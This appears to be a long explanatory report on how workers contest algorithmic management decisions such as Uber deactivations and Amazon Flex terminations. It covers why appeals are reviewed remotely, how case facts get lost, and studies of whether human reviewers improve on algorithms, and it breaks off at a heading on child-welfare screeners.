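# Remote appeals against algorithmic management decisions and what human review requires

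## Algorithmic management decisions and how workers appeal them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues coined the term in a 2015 study of American ride-hailing drivers. In *Algorithmic Management*, a 2021 review for the European Commission, Wood also found the practice in warehouses, shops, call centres, hotels and banks. The software need not be artificial intelligence. A rostering program counts, as does a handheld scanner that records how many items a warehouse worker picks in an hour.

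*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) divides an employer's control over work into direction (what to do, in what order and how fast), evaluation (checking the work and picking out those who fall short) and discipline (punishment and reward). Software now does some of each. Appeals, which are workers' requests that someone look again at a decision about them, come mostly from evaluation and discipline. They are often decided by a remote reviewer, who is away from the workplace and does not know the worker. The reviewer usually works from a case file, meaning the data, messages and documents on the screen. This file may lack situational knowledge, meaning facts about the worker, place and moment that mainly the people who were there know.

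A reviewer's physical distance from the worker and lack of information about the case are separate problems. A reviewer in another country who questions the worker may learn more than an on-site manager who just clicks "approve".

### The decisions that workers contest

Platform workers, whether employees or self-employed, receive paid tasks through a digital labour platform such as Uber or Deliveroo. The most serious decision they face is deactivation, the temporary or permanent removal of access to the app. The term's meaning varies even within one company. Uber's blog post *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) uses it only for permanent loss of access, while three consecutive days without access normally count as deactivation under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026). Counts of deactivations therefore depend on the definition used.

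The grounds in the Colorado policy include expired documents, failed background checks, rider complaints, low ratings and suspected fraud. One kind of suspected fraud is "time-on-trip fraud", a pattern of deliveries that take much longer than the GPS estimate and than other deliveries in the same city. A courier who stalls on purpose would produce this pattern, but one who is repeatedly assigned orders from slow restaurants presumably would too.

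Workers can also lose access to a platform because of low ratings. In Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a slide deck on the Minnesota labour department's website, a driver's rating is the average of the last 500 that passengers gave, and the minimum for Minneapolis and Saint Paul is 4.5 out of 5. A driver who falls below it loses access until they complete a course, and loses it permanently if the rating stays low. Other sanctions are milder and harder to notice. In a study that Wood reviews, Deliveroo riders in Berlin dropped in the ranking if they cancelled a shift at less than 24 hours' notice or logged in more than 15 minutes late. The top group could book the coming shifts from 11am on Monday, but the bottom group had to wait until 5pm, when the good ones might be gone. One British delivery app could also withhold a courier's automatic payment if the courier logged out before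 finishing every delivery.

Employees face similar decisions. Attendance point systems most resemble the Deliveroo ranking. Each lateness or absence adds to a running total, and at set totals the employer issues a warning or dismisses the worker. Warehouses usually measure speed. At one British Amazon site, software ranked workers and managers told the slowest tenth to hurry up. At another warehouse, workers learned by text message each morning whether they had lost their shift because of the previous day's productivity. In at least one American Amazon warehouse, the system generated dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, although managers could intervene.

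Call centres use software that scores an agent's speed, energy and empathy from their voice. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study of data workers and content moderators, records complaints of intrusive monitoring and low tolerance for mistakes. Algorithmic management also affects office staff. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which current and former Meta employees allege that the company used keystroke data and algorithmic rankings to choose whom to lay off, which disadvantaged people on maternity or disability leave. As far as ITPro reports, no court has yet tested that claim.

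### How common the tools are

The broadest figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. According to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief on the results, 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

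The OECD notes that these numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as an adopter if it has any one of fifteen tools, including software that records working time. The share of firms with a tool to sanction poor performance is more relevant to appeals. It was 14% across all six countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. The US figure is probably much higher than the average, since more than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools.

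Surveying workers gives lower figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) draws on a survey of every member state, which had 70,316 respondents according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. About 24% of EU workers had their schedules allocated automatically, and 21% had their tasks allocated that way. Automated evaluation was rarer, and most common among clerical workers. The two surveys are consistent, because a firm can have a tool that affects few of its staff. Online platform workers are far more exposed. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* classifies 43% of its respondents as working under a regime that combines heavy surveillance with discipline for poor performance.

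Chicago's register of rideshare deactivations provides one of the few public counts of sanctions against workers. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 drivers were removed and fewer than 4% of them returned. Alleged false documents or information accounted for just under 20% of Chicago's deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% so far in 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026). The register does not separate correct deactivations from mistaken ones, so the rise could reflect more forgery, more aggressive detection or both.

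### One case from complaint to reply

Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* describes a dispute from the initial data to the outcome. The driver had worked through Uber in Australia since October 2022.

The data in his case were complaints that riders submitted through the app about phone use while driving, speeding, tailgating, yelling at a customer, and later sexual comments and touching. Nobody from Uber was in the car. In other cases the data come from phone sensors, GPS or log-in records.

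Next, software flags a worker who may have broken a rule or missed a standard, using records that the company holds centrally. A flag can be based on a true fact and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Uber lists having several devices online at once under one account as a sign of fraud, and Gregory Hardin, a driver whom Walk-Morris interviewed, said Uber flagged and deactivated his account after he logged in on a new iPhone.

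A person may then check the flag. Uber stated in 2023 that support agents manually review all consumer reports, and its Colorado policy mentions fraud specialists. These reviewers generally work in a support centre or on a risk team that serves many cities. Dutch courts have examined the work of Uber's risk team. When the complaint about touching arrived in January 2024, Uber blocked the Australian driver's account, heard his denial, said it had conducted a review and restored his access. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, saw no evidence of what that review had involved.

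After a later complaint, Uber sent him a preliminary notice in June that he had "previously been reported for multiple instances of discrimination", and it permanently deactivated him two weeks later. Australian law requires such a warning, but elsewhere the notice may arrive with the sanction. Devins Baker, a California driver with about 18,000 rides and a rating of 4.96, told the Los Angeles Times that an automated message accused him of reckless driving and gave no details (*New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights. Here's how*, 2026). He can only guess that the cause was a hard stop on a freeway, which threw a passenger without a seat belt off the seat. The Los Angeles Times reports that he braked for a merging vehicle, while WTOP News' *Rideshare drivers sue Uber over being kicked off app in new challenge* (2026) reports that he braked for a person running across the road.

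To contest a deactivation, a driver normally goes back through the app. In Colorado the driver has 30 days to appeal, in writing, and may attach dashcam video, audio or a police report. Whoever answers first is rarely the person who decides. Deactivated drivers in California told WTOP News of apparent bots, then of agents who read from a script, appear to be in another country and seldom have the power to help. That is the workers' account, from people suing Uber or campaigning against it, and Uber's spokesperson| 

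called the lawsuit baseless and the appeals process clear. The Australian driver, when he asked for particulars, got replies from a chatbot that the tribunal described as "nonsensical".

The company's own process ends with its reply, and in Colorado Uber commits to sending a final determination within 14 days, barring circumstances outside its control. Its 2023 slides list three grounds for overturning a deactivation: new and relevant information, an error in the original process, or evidence that the rider complained to get a refund. Workers have to supply most of the new information, which is difficult if they don't know which trip is in question. The Australian driver won only at the tribunal, where Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran found the notices too general to answer and the investigation inadequate, and ordered Uber to reinstate him. The ruling does not establish that the riders lied. Uber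 argues that pressing complainants for detailed statements can retraumatise them, and critics of the new Australian protections worry that the rules put drivers accused of serious misconduct back on the road.

In a warehouse, the scanner supplies the data, a low score triggers an alert to a manager, and a supervisor brings the employee a printout, as in one British study that Wood cites. The first human check therefore happens on site, by someone who could look around and ask questions. Supervisors may not do so, since Wood finds that they trust the metrics a great deal. An appeal may then go to a more senior site manager or, in a large company, to a human resources service centre that handles cases for many sites. Researchers have studied this last step much less than they have studied platforms.

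### Three arrangements called "human review"

Human review means a person examines an automated or software-assisted decision before or after it takes effect. Companies and lawmakers use the phrase for arrangements that vary widely in how well they protect workers.

One form of human review is approval before the sanction, in which the software recommends an action and nothing happens to the worker until a person agrees. Uber said in 2023 that it bans no driver over a safety report without a human review. California's SB 947, signed in 2026, requires human oversight of this kind for firing and discipline but does not cover gig workers. The Dutch privacy regulator found that Uber's suspensions between 2018 and 2022 lacked it and fined the company about €825 million, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Approval prevents a wrongful loss of income if the approver really checks. However,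 the approver usually has only the file, because the worker may not yet know that anything is wrong.

Reconsideration happens after the sanction, when the worker appeals. Uber promises that a real person evaluates every appeal. The advantage of review at this stage is that the reviewer can hear the worker's side. However, the worker is already without pay, and the reviewer starts from a decision colleagues have already made. Reconsideration also helps only workers who appeal.

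In general supervision, staff oversee the system as a whole by auditing the software, adjusting thresholds or watching a dashboard, and they have the power to intervene. Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as an audit, an impact assessment, guidelines or worker consultation. Supervision can catch a faulty rule that affects thousands of people, but it doesn't help an individual driver unless somebody opens that driver's file.

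Wood offers a scale of automation for classifying these arrangements. Under "conditional" automation, the system needs a manager to respond at certain moments, and he places logistics firms such as Amazon roughly at this level. Under "high" automation, the system can act alone, although managers may overrule it. He places Uber and Deliveroo at this level, with some hesitation. At both levels, a company can truthfully say that humans oversee its decisions. To judge how meaningful that oversight is, a worker has to ask whether a person reviewed their particular case, and whether the review came before or after their income stopped.

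### Why employers centralise appeals

The most obvious reason for handling appeals remotely is the number of workers per manager. Lee and colleagues observed in 2015 that algorithms let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds of drivers, and thousands worldwide. A company built that way has no local supervisor to hear an appeal. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that Uber was never a taxi company with ordinary workplace relationships, so it had no older layer of management to turn to. Local review would also cost more, because it would mean hiring back some of the people the software made unnecessary, while a central desk can move staff to wherever the queue is longest.

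Employers also want consistent decisions. One of Uber's stated principles is that people in similar situations should receive the same treatment, and a single team using the same rules is more likely to achieve that than two hundred site managers. We think this is a serious argument, but it is limited because two cases that look identical in the file may involve different events.

The case for specialist reviewers is strongest in fraud appeals. Duplicate accounts, manipulated GPS signals and forged insurance cards leave traces across many accounts, which a manager who sees one worker at a time would miss. A specialist can also recognise innocent explanations, such as a fault in the app, that a generalist would not. But a specialist cannot work out from knowledge of fraud patterns why a particular courier was late.

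The last reason is protection from local favouritism. Kellogg and colleagues note that older forms of management relied on supervisors' direct observation and subjective judgement to evaluate workers. Supervisors can have friends and grudges among those workers, while a central reviewer is a stranger to them. However, the evidence that software and distance remove bias is thin. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. Jarrahi and colleagues add that systems can learn bias from an organisation's past decisions, and a central reviewer who relies on a biased score will pass the bias on. An impartial reviewer must have no stake in the outcome, but can still speak to the worker.

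## How knowledge of the circumstances is lost before the appeal

Speaking to the worker matters most when the case file lacks the fact that would decide the case. That fact can be lost at several points, some before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Most of these points appear in the case of Stephen Normandin, who delivered parcels in Phoenix for Amazon's gig-style delivery service, Flex. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) reports his account alongside those of other drivers and former Amazon staff.

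### From a locked gate to a rejected appeal

In August 2020 Normandin began having trouble delivering before dawn to apartment complexes whose gates were still locked. Amazon's instruction was to leave the parcels at the main office, which was also closed. He phoned the customer without success, then called driver support, which couldn't reach the customer either. Meanwhile he was running out of time to deliver.

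Flex rates drivers mostly on whether they collect parcels on time, deliver them within the expected window and follow customers' requests. If a locked gate stops a driver, the rating therefore reflects only a late or missing delivery. An Uber passenger sits in the same traffic jam as the driver and is less likely to blame them for the delay, but a customer waiting for a parcel does not know why it is late.

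Knowledge of the circumstances is also lost at the next stage, when software flags drivers for delays. Amazon Flex drivers deliver about 95% of packages on time and without problems, according to a person familiar with the programme, and Amazon's algorithms search the other 5% for patterns. This is a sensible way to find unreliable drivers, but it can also flag drivers who are repeatedly delayed by things outside their control. For example, a driver who keeps getting pre-dawn routes will keep finding gates locked, and the data will make him look unreliable.

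The category can also imply that a worker was at fault when they weren't. Neddra Lira, a Flex driver in Texas, found a nail in her tyre, and Amazon asked her to bring her packages back to the delivery station. She did, and her rating fell from "great" to "at risk" for abandoning the route. "Abandoning" implies that she chose to stop, so a reviewer who reads only that word has no reason to ask whether something was wrong with her car.

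Former Amazon employees told Bloomberg that the system's designers worked hard to allow for traffic jams and for trouble getting into apartment buildings. But a general allowance does much less for a driver who meets five obstacles in a week than for one who meets the usual number. The designers also made a larger mistake early on by giving drivers too little time to reach the station, and they fixed it only after ratings plunged across the programme. That mistake was visible in the totals because it affected everyone, whereas one driver's bad month would not be. A depot manager could have excused each of Normandin's delays on the morning it happened. When software does the rating, an excuse counts only if a designer thought of it in advance or somebody later overrules the result.

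On 2 October Normandin couldn't log in. He found a generic email saying that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level", with no mention of a delivery or a gate. Lira's notice was just as vague. Amazon told her one day that her standing was "currently great" and the next day that she had violated the terms of service. She asked what had gone wrong so that she could respond, but never got specifics. She estimated that she had delivered about 8,000 packages. A driver in that position has to guess which delivery to explain, and if the guess is wrong, the appeal doesn't address the actual complaint.

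Amazon gave both drivers ten days to appeal by email, where they could write freely. Other channels are more restrictive. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in the industry, reports that chat support handles penalties and deactivations poorly, and these are the subjects on which workers most need to explain themselves. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Uber told one suspended British driver not to call while its investigation was pending, according to Privacy International's *Driver X's story*. Even an appeal by email is limited by the evidence drivers have kept, and few photograph a locked gate in case they need the picture weeks later.

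Normandin's explanation did reach Amazon. He also asked for a review of his "entire delivery history", which would have shown his years of good ratings but came from the same system that had not recorded the gates. In its final email to Lira, Amazon said it had "taken another look at your history". Rereading a file can catch a misreading but can't reveal a cause that nobody entered, so a reviewer checking Normandin's story would have had to look outside the file, for instance at the support team's call records.

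The process did little to bring out missing facts. When Normandin sent additional information, he got back the same text under a different name, and people familiar with the system said that a machine probably wrote the first few replies. Managers who got involved usually reviewed cases hastily, if at all, because they had their own performance standards to meet. One former call centre employee said that dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled issues for millions of drivers. In those conditions, a reviewer can confirm a decision with a standard email but needs a reason to reverse it, and that reason depends on the missing fact.

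Amazon rejected Normandin's appeal on 28 October, after he had gone 26 days without Flex income. It wrote that it understood drivers have difficult days and sometimes face delays, and that "we have already taken this into account". The reply did not address what Normandin had written about his own delays, though Amazon may well have taken delays in general into account. Lira's rejection arrived the same day under the same name, "SYAM".

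Amazon's spokeswoman called the drivers' claims anecdotal and said the company investigates all driver appeals. The law student Bajgiran claims that drivers can appeal only to a bot. Bloomberg's sources said that drivers get automated replies first and a person is sometimes involved later. Amazon is right that the accounts of Bloomberg's 15 drivers, four of whom said the company had wrongly terminated them, cannot establish how often wrongful terminations happen. The former managers gave better evidence of why they happen, saying that Amazon expected mistaken firings and decided that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace.

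### Recorded, unrecorded and tacit knowledge

A fact can be missing from the reviewer's screen because nobody passed it on, nobody wrote it down, or it is hard to put into words. Each gap needs a different remedy, and companies can spend a lot of money on the wrong one.

A company can have the fact that explains a worker's absence and fail to pass it on, as Amazon did with employees on leave. The New York Times' *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem* (2021) cites current and former human resources staff who said Amazon had fired workers with medical problems and other crises after attendance software mistakenly marked them as no-shows. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, repeats the newspaper's finding that Amazon managed leave with a patchwork of programs that often didn't exchange information. In such a case, the attendance record correctly shows that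 the worker was absent, but the reason is in another system, so a reviewer who opened only the attendance record would confirm the dismissal.

Facts also get lost when a case passes from one person to another. For a time, Amazon sent employees who needed family or medical leave to an outside contractor, and Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon’s Heavily Automated HR Leaves Workers in Sick-Leave Limbo* lists missed return dates among the results. The Markup (2022) reported on a worker named Brooks, who caught Covid, found nobody to ask on site and emailed the central human resources desk. Several representatives replied in turn and gave her different instructions.

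The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient'* reports that Amazon's own administrators warned internally of "deficient processes" and of leave systems "prone to delay and error". In 2021 the company said it was still finding and repaying workers affected by a related pay error. In a recent lawsuit covered by HRKatha, a former employee claims that Amazon approved intermittent leave from February 2026 so he could care for his wife, failed to record it correctly in his attendance data and dismissed him. Responding to another lawsuit over attendance penalties, Amazon said that a dedicated team reviews each accommodation request individually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says*. Individual review is useful, but it will not correct the alleged recording error unless the person reviewing the absence can also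 see the approved leave.

One of these appeals did succeed. Amazon dismissed Bates, a union organiser at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, after she took medical leave for injuries at work. Her union said that the app Amazon uses for many human resources functions would not let her submit her doctors' documents. Amazon said, in Fortune (2023), that Bates had not responded to requests for more information, although the company could have made clearer what it wanted. It reinstated her with back pay and said its appeal process "continues to work as designed". Whoever first decided the case did not have the medical documents, and the appeal corrected this. But her appeal may have received more attention than most because she was a public figure in a union campaign.

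When relevant facts are stored in another system, the remedy is to connect the two systems, or at least to give the reviewer access to both. Interviewing the worker would often reveal that the leave was approved, but the connection would still be faulty for the next person who takes leave.

Better connections between databases would have helped Normandin much less, because none of them recorded the state of the gate. When somebody knows a fact that nobody has recorded, the company has to ask, preferably soon. The person who asks can be far away. Wood cites a study of food delivery in Germany in which Deliveroo and Foodora employed dispatchers who watched riders and orders in real time and helped solve problems. Foodora's app told riders to contact a dispatcher when an order was taking too long. A dispatcher who takes that call learns the cause while the rider is still at the restaurant, and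 if they write it down, a reviewer can read it a month later. Amazon could have done the same when Normandin called driver support. He said that Amazon had promised not to hold the incidents against him. If anyone logged that promise, the people who closed his account either did not see it or were not persuaded by it.

Tacit knowledge is what people use in their work but struggle to put into words. Normandin had delivered pizzas and newspapers before Flex, and he knew the shortcuts and where traffic jams up. Ryan Cope drove for Flex on winding dirt roads outside Denver, in snow, with customers who expected their packages within two hours. Cope could have written "the road was icy" on a form, but a reviewer who had never driven such a road could not tell from those words whether a 30-minute delay was due to careful driving or slacking.

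To close that gap, the company has to involve someone who has done the work or let its reviewers watch it being done. A longer appeal form will not close it. Data can help a little, since a reviewer might compare Cope's time with those of any other drivers on the same road that day.

### Support staff who cannot explain the flag

Reviewers and support staff can lack facts from the company's side as well as the worker's, because they may not know why the software raised the flag.

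Alexandru, a London Uber driver with about 6,000 trips and a rating of 4.99 out of 5, received two warnings in 2021 that Uber suspected fraud on his account. Privacy International's *Alexandru's story* describes how he phoned Uber to find out why. The agent, who seemed to him to be reading a script, said that the system detects fraud automatically and kept asking what he had done wrong. The agent listed typical causes, but none applied. He learned that agents could not escalate a warning to the specialised team, so he could find out more only if Uber suspended him.

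The person on the phone therefore did not know what Alexandru had done or what the software had detected, and asked him to explain both. He could not, because there was nothing to explain. *Gig workers pay a human price for being managed by algorithms* (Brancaccio and Conlon, 2021) reports that Uber apologised three months after he first got in touch and told him the warnings were a mistake. James Farrar, whose organisation Worker Info Exchange campaigns for drivers' access to their data, told Brancaccio and Conlon that Alexandru was told the cause was a glitch only after he had used his data protection rights.

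Uber told Privacy International that specialist teams of human reviewers always make the final decisions about drivers' accounts. This is compatible with everything Alexandru described, because Uber had made no final decision about him and so he never reached a specialist.

His caution also affected an elderly passenger whose daughter had entered the wrong postcode when booking. She begged him to take her to her real address. He worried that leaving the booked route would break Uber's policy and get him suspended. He knew why a detour was right but had no confidence that anyone judging the GPS trace would learn the reason.

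The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier, is better documented because it went to an employment tribunal. Uber asked couriers for selfies and compared them with their profile photos to stop people sharing accounts. On the evening of 30 April 2021, it told Manjang it was removing him for sharing his account. Later that night, it told him he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm was racist and asked for a person to look at his photos. By eleven the next morning, an agent called Ken had told him the decision stood.

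Uber later gave a very different account, recorded in the Employment Tribunals' preliminary judgment *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022). According to Uber, Manjang had 43 checks in under eight months. He chose a computer check for 36 and passed them all. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed once, in December 2020, when the reviewers decided that his selfie did not match. Uber said it then removed him in April because the times and locations of four attempted log-ins suggested that more than one person was using the account.

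According to that account, people at each stage lacked different information. The December reviewers had a dark photograph and did not know where Manjang had taken it. In Privacy International's *Pa's story*, Manjang says he often had to adjust the lights inside his car to get a picture accepted. In May his complaint went to a support team that had no access to the face-check records and failed to forward it to the reviewers who should have handled it. When Uber did review the case, it could no longer view the December selfie for privacy reasons. It restored his account in September because it could not confirm the failed check, but did not tell him. Staff later recovered the photo and judged that it probably showed Manjang.

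Manjang also lacked information, since both sides accept that Uber did not give him the correct reasons at the time. If Uber's later account is right, he spent that night contesting a facial recognition result when the trigger was a set of log-ins that nobody had mentioned. He may have had an innocent explanation for them, but he had no reason to offer it. A misleading notice can therefore keep the reviewer from getting information that the worker would have given.

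No tribunal has tested Uber's account at a full hearing. The judge had seen no documents showing the unusual log-ins and refused to dismiss the claim before full disclosure. Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) largely confirmed that refusal, and Manjang later accepted a settlement. Uber admitted mistakes in handling his complaint but denied that they were related to race. In BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the company maintained that its checks include "robust human review". People reviewed Manjang's photo, and by Uber's own account they probably made a mistake.

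### Hayek on what statistics leave out

The classic argument about this kind of knowledge comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether a central authority could plan an economy as well as many separate people deciding for themselves. He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Almost everyone has some knowledge like this that no one else has.

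Hayek also explained why the centre can't simply collect this knowledge. Compiling statistics means treating different things as the same, which discards differences in location, quality and other particulars that may matter a great deal for a specific decision. He concluded that a planner who relies on statistics must find some way to leave decisions that depend on these particulars to the "man on the spot". A flag discards particulars in the same way. To count late deliveries, Amazon has to treat a delivery delayed by a locked gate the same as one delayed because the driver took a long breakfast.

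Hayek's solution to the problem is prices, and this is where the comparison with appeals fails. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise. Hayek stresses that they need not know whether a new use for tin has appeared or a source of supply has gone. A driver's rating works a little like a price when Amazon uses it to assign routes, because a customer who wants a package by noon doesn't care why a driver tends to be late. But an appeal is about why the driver was late. A rating that leaves out causes may be adequate for planning deliveries and still be a poor basis for ending someone's work.

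Hayek's planner also faces a harder task than a reviewer does. The planner must keep up with countless changes across an economy, while a reviewer has one case and, in Normandin's, had almost four weeks, which is plenty of time for a phone call. Hayek wrote that others can use a person's local knowledge if they make the decision with that person's "active coöperation". His essay therefore supports the modest claim that somebody has to ask the person who has the local knowledge, but not the claim that only an on-site manager can decide an appeal.

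His examples are also mostly of people who profit by being right. A shipper loses money if he is wrong about an empty hold, but a worker who appeals gains from being believed, whether or not the story is true.

### Grudges, favouritism and partial views

The main objection to relying on people who were there is that they may lie or be biased. A courier who overslept can blame the delay on a gate, and supervisors have friends and grudges whose influence central review is meant to exclude. People on the spot also see only their own part of events. Hayek concedes this, writing that the man on the spot cannot decide solely on his "limited but intimate knowledge" of his surroundings. If two people had been using Manjang's account, a colleague who saw him deliver every evening would not have known, but the log-in records might have shown it.

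The objection is a good reason not to let the local manager decide alone. It is a weaker reason to leave local people out, because a company can take their evidence without letting them make the decision. A central reviewer can ask the courier about the gate, ask staff at the complex when it is unlocked in the morning, and rely on neither answer until the two are consistent. The reviewer can also give little weight to the account of a supervisor who has quarrelled with the worker, if someone mentions the quarrel.

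A file reviewed remotely can still reflect personal grudges, because much of its data comes from people who were present, including the customers who rate drivers and complain about them. A complaint that a rider made out of malice or to get a refund looks like any other in the file, and the reviewer is less likely to notice the motive than a supervisor who heard the argument.

How much the objection matters depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. It hardly applies to an approved leave, since the approval exists whatever the local manager thinks of the employee. It applies somewhat to the locked gate, where a witness may lie but a reviewer can usually check the story against other evidence. It is most serious for tacit knowledge. When an experienced supervisor says that a driver did well to get through in that weather, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether this is expert judgement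 or friendship, and the supervisor may not be sure either. A second opinion from someone who knows the work but not the driver would help to distinguish the two.

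## Evidence on whether human reviewers improve automated decisions

Human review helps workers only if the reviewer can tell whether the software flagged them correctly. Reviewers can accept the software's output when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, so how often they disagree with it is little evidence of whether they improve its decisions. Researchers need to know how the cases turned out, and most of the useful studies come from hiring, bail and child protection, where records later show whether the employee stayed, the defendant returned to court or the family needed help.

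### Recent experiments in hiring

In the clearest recent experiment on personnel decisions, people mostly followed biased AI recommendations instead of correcting them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates, some of whom saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preferences, and when it was severely biased, they picked its favoured candidates about 90% of the time.

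The participants did not show this racial skew when they worked alone, so it came from the recommendations. Relying on them to check the severely biased system would have removed very little of its bias. Many companies do rely on such checks. In a survey cited by HCAMag, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. However, the experiment's hiring decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers measured whom people chose, not whether those candidates would have been good at the job.

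*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that recruiters' own candidate lists were fairer than an algorithm's, and that the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the algorithm's recommendations before searching for themselves. The study analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the recruiter first sees a list of candidates that the algorithm recommends, which they can assess or skip, and then searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The study measured fairness by whether men and women with comparable qualifications had the same chance of selection.

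This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment, because recruiters chose when to consult the algorithm, often based on how hard the job seemed to fill. Equal treatment of men and women is also only one part of a good decision. But the Jobindex recruiters could search for candidates without the algorithm and compare its recommendations with their own results, and the database hid names, photos and gender. These conditions may explain some of the difference between the two results, although one study concerned race and the other gender.

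The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. People reviewing appeals can face the same disincentive, since upholding a decision usually takes less work than reversing it.

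None of these experiments involves a reviewer deciding whether to sack someone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, warns that human review is "not a cost-free oracle" and calls for trials that compare people working alone with people who see an AI prediction, with and without the evidence behind it. It also covers a randomised field study by Jabarian and Henkel in which an AI voice system conducted job interviews and human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. The study followed the new hires into their jobs, but it tested who should conduct the interview, so it can't show whether recruiters improve on an AI's judgement.

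### Managers and judges who overruled the system

The older studies of overrides have better data on outcomes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (highest), yellow or red (lowest). Managers could also use CVs and interviews, and could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant while another with a higher rating went unhired.

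They then compared 445 managers, who together hired about 91,000 people after testing began. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose job tenures were 6–7% shorter, or roughly a week for the median worker, who stayed 99 days. Testing lengthened tenures by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by less than a tenth at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

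Managers might have had good reasons that tenure doesn't capture, such as accepting a shorter stay in return for a faster worker. Hoffman and colleagues had output data for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign of this. Some apparent exceptions might also have been cases where green applicants turned the job down, since the researchers could not see job offers. The result held when they looked only at applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as hires. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over, and who started in a later month, also stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Some doubt remains because managers' willingness to make exceptions was not randomly assigned, but the checks all support the same conclusion.

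This suggests that talking to the worker may not be enough. The managers had information from interviews that the test lacked, yet those who most often trusted their own judgement did worst. An interview can supply relevant facts, but it also exposes the manager to irrelevant details, such as a handshake or a shared hobby. The study doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, or that a firm should allow none.

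Bail decisions are a closer parallel to reviewing a case file. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

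Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because a judge who releases more defendants will usually see more misconduct, however skilled she is. The researchers therefore compared them at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those people with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. The court assigned judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the researchers could use results from more lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

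On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm. These judges were similar to their colleagues in experience, politics and demographic background, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

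The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The difference seems to lie in how judges handled facts that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. This part of the study is more tentative than the main result, but a reviewer of Uber complaints could plausibly react the same way after a bad case in the news.

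Most of these judges were, in effect, remote reviewers. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant appeared by video from jail, typically for less than five minutes, and the judge seldom asked anything. The successful minority therefore found useful information in the report, but it included facts the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, details of the charges and an officer's comments. Amazon's reviewers may have had no such extra facts about Flex drivers.

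### Child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

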